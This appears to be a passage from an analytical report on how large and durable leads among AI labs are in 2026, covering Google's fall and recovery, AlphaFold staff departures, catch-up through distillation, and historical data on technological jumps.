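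The rankings also come from different versions of the index. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to agent tasks, which were one of Google's weaknesses. The day before Carbon took first place, the index had its most radical change yet, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. It now included many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, and Chinese open models' scores fell by tens of per cent overnight. These changes could have exaggerated both Google's fall and its recovery, but they can't explain why its flagship was late.

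### Why did Google fall behind?

Three Google DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). One said the mistakes began in summer 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat. Their account is hard to reconcile with the February results, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first on both agent-based coding and the whole index. Google may have led briefly and then stopped improving, or the test may not have measured what programmers needed from a working tool.

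Reuters' *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader* connects the neglect of coding to the size of the organisation. Two of its sources said a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders left fewer resources for coding. Google's cloud business was also competing with DeepMind for the company's own AI chips. *谷歌AI人事动荡*, a Chinese commentary (肖, 2026), argues that such conflicts follow from Google's strategy of being at the frontier in everything from chips and cloud computing to models and apps.

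Google merged two laboratories in 2023, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, but their researchers kept working on separate continents. The distance also slowed decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*.

These accounts suggest that the drawbacks of breadth came at least as much from Google's commercial businesses as from its scientific projects. Nobody quoted in them says that AlphaFold used up the chips needed for coding. A company with protein and weather teams but no search engine might have had fewer distractions.

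Google's shortage of chips also affected which models improved. Flash models need less computing to modify than the larger Pro models, so several teams could test different ideas on them at once. On a test of making changes to existing software, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each succeeded about 74% of the time, but Gemini cost $2.36 per task and Opus cost $11.84. Shao also reports that Google said long-running loops of AI agents had helped evaluate and refine the Flash model. Google was therefore making rapid progress on small models while its flagship model was behind schedule.

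Google's spokesperson told Nolan that the company needed to improve at coding and agents and that its teams were working on both. Google declined to comment to Reuters on the claims about disputes and bureaucracy. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told investors that it would keep adding infrastructure to relieve the shortage of chips. Executives also said that Google was at the frontier in some areas, such as generating video.

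On 5 August, Google reorganised the laboratory. Hassabis gave up daily management and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over, reporting directly to Pichai. Hassabis still presented breadth as a strength. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, written with Pichai, he told staff that Google was "the only company that has the full stack" and had all the ingredients to lead.

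Google had been moving more people and chips into coding since the start of the year, and by April it had a special coding team, with its co-founder Sergey Brin involved. Carbon's first place in October might mean that concentrating on coding worked. But both of Google's previous Pro releases had also gone straight to first place, as FutureSearch pointed out in August, so a new generation of Gemini might have done the same without the change of strategy. Despite its first place, Carbon was worse at programming than Claude Opus 5.5 working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

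### What happened to the AlphaFold team

Google DeepMind has broken up the team that built AlphaFold, its best-known specialised AI system. Most of the original AlphaFold authors moved to work on Gemini, enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, or to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, and nearly a quarter left Google DeepMind altogether, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science research, said the laboratory had spent nine years organising projects around "grand challenges" and that "the strategy has evolved". The laboratory now also builds systems based on Gemini to help scientists and eventually automate some of their work.

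John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, first moved to Google's coding team with his colleague Jonas Adler. In June 2026 Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, and Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, followed. In the week of Jumper's announcement, Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI.

These moves could mean that Google was finally combining its fields. Researchers who know how to train a protein model may have useful ideas about training Gemini, and those ideas had less chance to spread while the researchers worked in separate teams. The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* interprets the moves less favourably, as the laboratory best known for deep science joining the same language-model race as everyone else. Jumper's move into coding fits this view, because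 coding was where Google most urgently needed to catch up.

Biologists outside Google were less worried. John Moult, who co-founded the main competition for predicting protein structures, told Scientific American that the laboratory had achieved its goal and that others were now continuing the work. A spokesperson for the laboratory said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, before Google's difficulties in 2026. So the end of the AlphaFold team doesn't necessarily mean that breadth failed.

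The departures also had causes unrelated to breadth. Employees told Nolan about aggressive recruitment by rivals, exhaustion, frustration at being behind, and the hope of becoming rich when Anthropic or OpenAI went public. Google replied that people often move between technology companies. Whatever the cause, Anthropic gained people who had built AlphaFold, Google's most successful specialist system, without buying the system itself. Staff know-how is one of the main advantages of owning many systems, but an organisation can lose it when staff leave.

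### Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic concentrated on coding early and broadened later. It used the technology behind Claude Code to build Cowork, which lets people who don't program hand over jobs such as organising files and drafting documents. In 2026 it launched Claude Science for biology and drug discovery. This is an economy of scope too, but it comes from using one strong skill in several products instead of combining separate systems.

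Anthropic's focus on coding may have worked so well because coding is directly useful for AI research. But Claude was always a general model, so Anthropic's success doesn't show that narrow training beats broad training. Anthropic is also easy to single out because it succeeded. Several smaller companies focused on coding and never came close to the lead.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, has expanded into AI through acquisitions. It has owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, since February 2026 (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, November 2026). It also bought the coding tool Cursor, which it had renamed Grok Build by early December (DevOps.com, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build*, December 2026). If customers allow it, a popular coding tool could give xAI training data that a new model lacks, such as records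 of which suggested changes programmers kept and which they deleted.

So far the combination has not produced a leading model. In late October, Grok 4.7 scored 34 on the index that Carbon led with 59, although Tom's Hardware reports that Grok 4.7 beat Carbon on knowledge work. Musk said in November that the next version, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, but predicted that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months (by about February 2027). Turning a newly acquired company's data into better training takes time, so Grok 4.7's low score is weak evidence about what the purchase of Cursor will achieve. Even if Grok 5 does pass Opus 5.5, outsiders will need to know how much of the improvement came from Cursor rather than from more chips or a larger model.

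### Systems that Google owned but didn't combine

Google's record doesn't show whether combining AI systems works, because Google owned many systems that it never closely combined. Even if AlphaFold were the best protein model in the world, Gemini would score no higher on a programming test. The index also doesn't measure protein prediction or weather forecasting, so the rankings leave out any advantage that Google's breadth gives it in those fields.

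Google moved AlphaFold researchers into coding partly because it was already behind, so someone comparing companies might wrongly conclude that breaking up science teams causes a company to fall behind. There are also only a handful of leading laboratories, and they differ in chips, pay, management and location as well as in breadth. Without its science teams, Google might have recovered sooner, or it might never have reached first place in 2025.

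Breadth may do more to keep a company competitive than to put it far ahead. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well without the best model because it also owns chips, a cloud business and widely used products. Google planned to invest up to $205 billion in 2026 even while its flagship was months late. To keep a long lead, a competitor would have to outlast Google, which can survive falling behind for half a year and then return to first place.

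## Would rivals catch up before a lead mattered?

On public tests, rivals have usually matched the best AI models within two to seven months. A company that jumped ahead by combining its systems should therefore expect a rival to catch up within a year. Whether the lead would matter before then depends on how fast AI is improving and how quickly the company can use its head start. The lead may also be longer than it looks on public tests, because companies have better models than the ones they release.

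### What makes competitors differ

In November 2008, Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asked how much better the best one would be than the second best. He listed factors that would affect this gap, and Yudkowsky agreed with all of them (Hanson and Yudkowsky).

Whether rivals catch up depends partly on how much firms' resources vary, and in AI they vary enormously. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI's advantage was even larger. Yet *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, reports that a Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in June 2026, only 3.4 months after GPT-5.4's release. Followers can spend much less because the leader has already found out what works.

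Leads also grow if winning one round helps a firm win the next, which Hanson called cumulative advantage. AI companies have this advantage when revenue from one model pays for more chips, or when the model speeds up research on its successor.

Having more competitors shrinks the lead. Suppose each laboratory's next score is drawn at random from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With two laboratories, the winner leads the runner-up by about 11 points on average. With five, the average lead is about 7 points, and with ten it is about 5. The winner's score also rises, on average, as more laboratories join.

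Hanson's "lumpy design" factor is the most relevant to combining AI systems. A design is lumpy if its quality depends on a few crucial choices, so a firm that gets them right can jump ahead. But rivals can often copy a crucial choice quickly once they know about it. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which came from a Chinese company switching to reasoning models faster than many American ones did. Moonshot's Kimi K3 instead came from good work in many familiar areas, such as data, algorithms and training environments. Combining specialists could produce a large jump if it depends on one clever idea, but rivals could soon copy it. If it depends on thousands of details, copying will take longer, but the leader will probably have improved gradually.

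Hanson thought that shared standards and leaks of information would keep leads small. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while the inventors of farming and industry gained much less over their competitors. He attributed this difference mainly to leaks. Hanson (2019), in *How lumpy AI services?*, later recalled that Marx and Engels had expected a monopolist to dominate each industry.

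### Can AI projects exchange what they have learned?

In "Shared AI Wins" (December 2008), Hanson argued that new technologies start out in many odd forms, such as steam-powered cars, and then settle on a standard one. Firms that keep to their own standards tend to lose out. He expected that a large community whose members could use each other's improvements would beat a loner who started from scratch. He also thought an AI would need a great deal of knowledge as well as a good design. He cited Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, as an example of taking that need seriously.

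Yudkowsky had argued a few days earlier that AI projects were too different to exchange much of what they learned. If two AIs each see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". An AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code. Improvements, and any further improvements they led to, would therefore stay with the AI that made them. He allowed that AIs with the same design and programmers might share what they had learned, with a fair amount of work.

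Yudkowsky was largely right about weights, since companies can merge only models that share a base, which is close to the exception he allowed. He also thought cheaper computing was one reason improvements would stay local, because it makes it easier to share data and let each AI do its own learning. In practice, ordinary text has become the common language he thought AIs would lack, and learning from shared data has given rivals a way to copy each other, because one language model can learn from another's answers.

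Hanson was right about standards. The leading language models have similar designs, and Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American and Chinese laboratories largely train on the same, mostly Western, internet. But Hanson was wrong to call it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right design could produce human-level intelligence. Today's models are much closer to that than to Cyc. In his defence, he told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit much of what people had already worked out, and models do this when they learn from human writing.

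On the narrower question of whether AI companies can copy each other's skills, Hanson's view has held up better.

### How far behind are the followers?

Most estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The usual method is to take a new open model's score and find when a public closed model first reached it. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range is level with the best closed model of the same month, so an estimate of the lag for any single model is very rough.

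Others use different tests. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index because the tests in the company's better-known Intelligence Index change between versions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds an estimate for hacking alone.

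| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, from 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models at hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models by length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
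| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo on the day its weights came out | 175 days |

The most important difference in the table is between public and private benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so some of the catching up on public benchmarks may not carry over to new problems. Kimi K3 may be an example. In Moonshot's published results, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But it was far behind the leading models at hacking, and The Decoder reports that it also lagged in mathematics.

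In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later as a sign of how fast an American lead could shrink. But K3 came close on general benchmarks, which are not a direct test of Amodei's claim about hacking. Epoch AI's later estimate for hacking is at the low end of his range.

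A follower's lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when its weights came out, and 93 days behind on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. If a company releases a model every six months and each is two months behind at release, the company will be eight months behind just before its next release and five months behind on average.

Scores on the Intelligence Index are harder to compare over time. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on 23 October, behind Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both on 53. Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released better models in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had changed its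 tests, which sharply lowered Chinese open models' scores. Raschka's figures suggest a much smaller change.

A leading company's nearest public rival is often only weeks behind. Comparisons of open and closed models miss this because the leader's closest competitors are usually other American companies with closed models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol one point behind Claude Fable 5, at roughly a third of the cost per task. Google went from tenth to first in under two months that autumn.

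### Two companies, the same theorem

Mathematics offers another way to estimate leads, because two companies sometimes solve the same famous problem. In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for many variables so that a list of short conditions all hold. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that one of the company's internal models had found the central algorithm on 16 October.

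On this problem, Anthropic was at most ten days ahead of OpenAI. But OpenAI could have been more than ten days ahead of Anthropic, since it might have found its proof well before publishing it.

It happened again on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP had been unproven since the 1970s. The theorem implies that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate a matrix's permanent, a sum of products of its entries.

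Two such coincidences in five weeks are hard to explain if one company is a year ahead, but they are weaker evidence against smaller leads. A company that has held back a result may publish it on hearing that a rival is about to publish, making the discoveries look closer together than they were. Rumours can also help the second team, which can direct its computing power at a problem once it knows there is a solution. And some results have no obvious match from a rival. In *AI #196*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Claude and Levent Alpöge, so Anthropic may have been some way ahead on that problem.

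### How skills reach rivals

Papers are the simplest route, and DeepSeek's published method for consolidating specialists is an example.

A product can reveal an idea even if its maker publishes no details. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and its users could see that longer thinking led to better answers. DeepSeek-R1 reached the same level 130 days later, by Raschka's count. A rival that saw one company's combined system solve problems in both biology and engineering would know the approach was worth trying, though it might not know how to build such a system.

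Staff who change employers can supply the missing details. The AlphaFold researchers who moved to Anthropic, for example, took their experience with them. This route works better between American companies than from America to China. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies also pay about an eighth as much as the leading American laboratories. But one well-informed person may be enough to pass on a method. Qian lists Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, among the prominent researchers who have returned from the United States.

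Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, lets a rival copy skills without understanding how the leader produced them. The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's weakness at hacking and maths could be a sign of distillation, since a model trained this way may copy common skills better than rare ones. The same pattern could also come from having fewer chips or from concentrating on popular tests. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

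Distillation is one of the best ways for a company to combine the skills of its specialist systems in a single model, but once the company sells that model, rivals can try to distil it too. They will learn less from each answer than the owner did, since they usually see only the text, but they need to study only one model to learn about every field. If the company keeps its specialist systems separate and sells only the final results of their combined work, rivals can't see which system did what, so they have less to copy.

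### What slows the spread

Keeping a model private is the surest protection, because nobody can distil a model they can't use. But the owner gives up the revenue from selling access, and staff who know how the model works may still leave.

A company can also sell a model while keeping its methods secret, as Anthropic did when it removed evidence from METR's report. Secrecy is most valuable when rivals remain open, because a company that publishes nothing can still read what they publish. But the followers are becoming less open too. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, developers of open-weight models are taking longer to release the weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta has moved from open to closed models, and Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a stricter licence than Kimi K2. If this continues, followers will learn less from one another.

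The size of an open-weight model also limits who can run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. A rival laboratory can manage that, but most companies that download the model can't.

Chip controls slow rivals that already know what to do. Qian argues that China's main constraint is the supply of advanced chips and memory, and that its abundant electricity can't make up for the shortage. Chinese companies had partly avoided the controls by renting chips in foreign data centres, until an American rule of November 2026 required licences for many such arrangements. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If its new models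 still arrived only two months behind, moving from six-monthly to yearly releases would raise its average lag from five months to eight. In practice, each new model would probably also arrive further behind.

Limits on distillation are harder to enforce. @IT reports that AI companies complain about breaches of their terms of service rather than of copyright, because copyright law is unclear. In July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up its accusations against Chinese companies and suggested sanctions or a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Within days, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models. They included Google and OpenAI, whose own models rivals might distil.

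### When a few months are enough

In his 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo's point was that rivals who are only months behind can be far behind in ability if progress is fast. If ability doubles at a steady rate, then:

leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Lag | Ability doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
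|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |

A six-month lag means a 1.4-fold gap in ability if ability doubles every year, but a fourfold gap if it doubles every three months. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, if open models lag by 4.4 months, the best closed models could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can.

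The usual reply, which Kokotajlo came to accept, is that faster progress also shortens the lag. Suppose a rival needs six months to copy an advance, with four months of research and two months of waiting for chips and training. If AI then makes everyone's research four times as fast, copying takes three months. If the doubling time also falls from twelve months to three, the gap grows from 1.4-fold to twofold, whereas it would have grown to fourfold if copying still took six months. The reply is only partly right in this example, because the gap stays the same only if the lag shrinks by the same proportion as the doubling time, and the two months of waiting didn't shrink. If the rival's own AI is worse and only doubles the speed of its research, copying takes four months and the gap is 2.5-fold.

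Followers may also be improving faster than leaders. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If leaders and followers both kept improving at their current rates, open models would catch up in roughly a year. But followers can move fast partly because they can copy the leaders, so they would probably slow down as they caught up.

Another reply is that the leader needs time to turn ability into power. A company with a much better design for a chip or a drug still has to manufacture it, and a rival could catch up before the first factory opens. Hanson's list also includes interdependence between firms. A leading AI company buys chips and electricity from suppliers who can raise their prices and who also sell to its competitors.

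Hacking is different, because an attacker can use a new ability the same day. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A lead of a few weeks might therefore be valuable. However, GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the leaders at hacking, which shows that a model doesn't need to be the best to do damage.

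A leader might also use its head start to slow down. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only as far as their lead over China allows. By this reasoning, a company or country with a six-month lead could spend up to six months on extra safety work without falling behind. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer.

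### Leads that no ranking shows

Public rankings compare release dates, but a company gets the benefit of a model as soon as its own researchers can use it. The true lag between two companies is:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Raschka's 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the time between the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and the release of Kimi's weights. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. Outsiders seldom learn when a laboratory's internal model first reached a given level, so the true lag between the internal models could be different. As a hypothetical example, if Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for four months before releasing it, and Moonshot had used its own model for one month before selling access, the true lag would be nearly five months. If both had waited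 equally long, it would still be 52 days.

The companies have better models than they sell. OpenAI used one for its Navier–Stokes proof. In November 2026 it published the log-perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model.

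That further gap is hard to convert into months. By the same measure, OpenAI's base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although better post-training made its finished models far more useful over that time. The scores also depend on the text used for the test and on how each model divides text into tokens, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI's internal model is better than Anthropic's.

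A large hidden lead is therefore possible, but several companies could also have hidden models of similar quality. The two pairs of matching proofs make the second possibility more likely for OpenAI and Anthropic, since both used models unavailable to the public. The proofs are weaker evidence about Google, and almost no evidence about fields such as biology, where a company could be well ahead without its lead showing up in mathematical proofs. An outside evaluator could settle the question by giving every company's best internal model the same unpublished tasks on the same day.

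## How often does progress jump, and what do forecasters expect?

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts looked for them where it most expected to find them, but confirmed only ten events that clearly put some measure of progress more than a century ahead of its past trend. AI progress has sped up in recent years at more than one company, mostly through a faster trend rather than single jumps. The best-known forecasts are much more about when powerful AI will arrive than about how far ahead its first owner will be.

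### Thirty-eight trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas. The researchers started with inventions that looked abrupt, such as the cotton gin, then collected suggestions and found measures with enough historical data. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred years.

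They found 88 jumps, 39 of them larger than a century of progress. But many of these rest on patchy data or a debatable choice of trend, and only 14 of the 39 were clear breaks from a well-established trend.

The Great Eastern, a British steamship of 1858, shows how much the choice of trend matters. Its size was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on the Royal Navy's largest warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the growth of ships was itself speeding up. It remained the largest ship ever built for about forty years but lost its owners a great deal of money, so even a huge jump and a long lead need not bring any power.

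Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, raised the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic by 2,085 years' worth, because messages had previously gone by ship.

The investigation also covered two AI cases, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was AlexNet, the image-recognition model that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, though only two years of earlier competition results were available for comparison.

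Jumps were much more common on some kinds of measure than on others:

| Kind of measure | Trends studied | With a jump of over 10 years | With a jump of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature, such as the brightness of a lamp | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance of a product, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
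| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Engineers can often push one feature very far by sacrificing others, but performance depends on many things. A sudden record on one AI benchmark would therefore be less surprising and less important than a sudden rise in the amount of useful work AI can do. But six performance trends are too few to be confident about this.

### From history to a probability

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are something like an upper limit for technology in general. They are also hard to turn into a probability for AI. The average trend had one large, clear jump per thousand years, which suggests a 0.1% chance in any year. But 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps. If an AI index gets 20 new records a year, that suggests about a 25% chance of at least one such jump each year.

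The yearly figure is probably too low for AI, because some of the historical trends include thousands of years with almost no progress. The figure per record is probably too high, because AI companies release new models every few months, which divides their progress into small steps.

By this standard, a jump in AI would also have to be very large. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a ten-year jump would mean a gain of about 140 points in one release. On the same index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores only about 17 points higher than OpenAI's o1-mini, which came out 14 months earlier.

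### Did any past jump come from joining existing technologies?

At least two jumps came partly from combining existing technologies. The ship Great Eastern had an iron hull, sails, paddle wheels and a screw propeller, all of which earlier ships had used. The transatlantic cable combined the electric telegraph with a waterproof insulator and ships that could carry thousands of kilometres of wire. The Great Eastern laid the cable of 1866, which AI Impacts counts as another jump, equal to 1,335 years of progress at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, depended on fission, which scientists had discovered only a few years earlier, and a 140-year jump in superconductors in 1987 came from a new material.

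These examples don't give a base rate for combinations. AI Impacts doesn't classify its cases by whether they combined earlier inventions, and nearly every invention reuses older ones. A base rate would also require a count of the combinations that produced no jump. The telegraph cable is also a poor model for AI because it was useless until it crossed the whole Atlantic, while most AI skills are useful before they are complete.

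However, a combined AI system might show a jump on a measure nobody had been tracking. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method. AI Impacts had heard people call this a jump in the ability to play several games with one system. It had not investigated the claim, but asked whether anyone had previously tried to improve on that measure. Similarly, the number of sciences in which one model can do research on its own might go from zero to three in a single release.

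AI Impacts leaves such first steps out of its count, because any rise from zero would equal infinitely many years of progress. It argues that if the new ability were important, some older and broader measure would jump too, such as the profit a company can make from given resources. This is a good test for a combined system. If a company announced the first model to master biology, mathematics and engineering together, observers could check whether the company also developed drugs or chips much faster than before.

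### The speed-ups of 2024 and 2025

For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to the earlier data on four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the measures. Two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, best explained the acceleration. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

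The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on this kind of task, though there was only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

Different companies seem to have accelerated at different times. After METR's report on Anthropic, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. On this account, each company doubled its speed once, rather than the frontier doubling its speed twice, and Anthropic may have been late to get large gains from training models to reason.

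METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to help from AI. If Anthropic was instead catching up on a training method, its progress should settle at the new rate, whereas progress should keep getting faster if better AI keeps speeding up AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press article, says that three unreleased Anthropic models scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. That is about 42 points a year, compared with about 29 on the trend METR had fitted. It looks like further acceleration, but three models are too few to tell.

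A company can get ahead without a jump by adopting a better method first. Suppose two companies are level and each gains 7 points a year. If one doubles its pace a year before the other does, it will be 7 points ahead by the time the other speeds up, which is six months of progress at the new rate.

### Mythos and Gemini 4

Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared in April 2026, is the best recent candidate for a jump by one company. Anthropic's unreleased models kept improving at a faster rate, which rules out a single step at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, though Mowshowitz says one could argue for that from public models alone. Forum user dprkay (2026) finds in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the data well.

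Part of that jump may come from the model's size. Mythos belongs to a new family above Opus, previously Anthropic's largest, so the difference between them reflects a change of model class as well as progress over time. The jump was also less obvious on Epoch AI's own index. In May the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, cited a chart by Ramez Naam on which Mythos was not far from the trend (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*).

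Gemini 4 is a weaker candidate because its rise to first place in October was mostly Google catching up, on an index that had just changed its tests. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group's own index also moved to a new statistical method on 4 November, a week after Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. A difference between scores from October and late November may therefore reflect the new method as well as the new model.

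### The length of tasks

METR rates a model by the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the record as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Opus 4.6 doubled the task length GPT-5.2 had reached two months earlier. If the normal doubling time is four months, Opus was about two months ahead of the trend. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which means Opus's task length could be anywhere from slightly shorter than GPT-5.2's to 11 times as long. The interval is so wide because Opus solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR had few tasks hard enough to find its limit.

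Mythos reached about 16 hours, according to Marcus. The record two months earlier was 12 hours, and the trend of doubling every four months would predict 17, so there was no jump on this measure. The record has also passed back and forth between OpenAI and Anthropic.

The same proportional increase in task length is easier to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The systems found tasks that take people 30 minutes hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the apparent leap from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the easy range, so it may be due more to the task-length scale than to the models. The gains since then are all on longer tasks,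 so this can't explain them.

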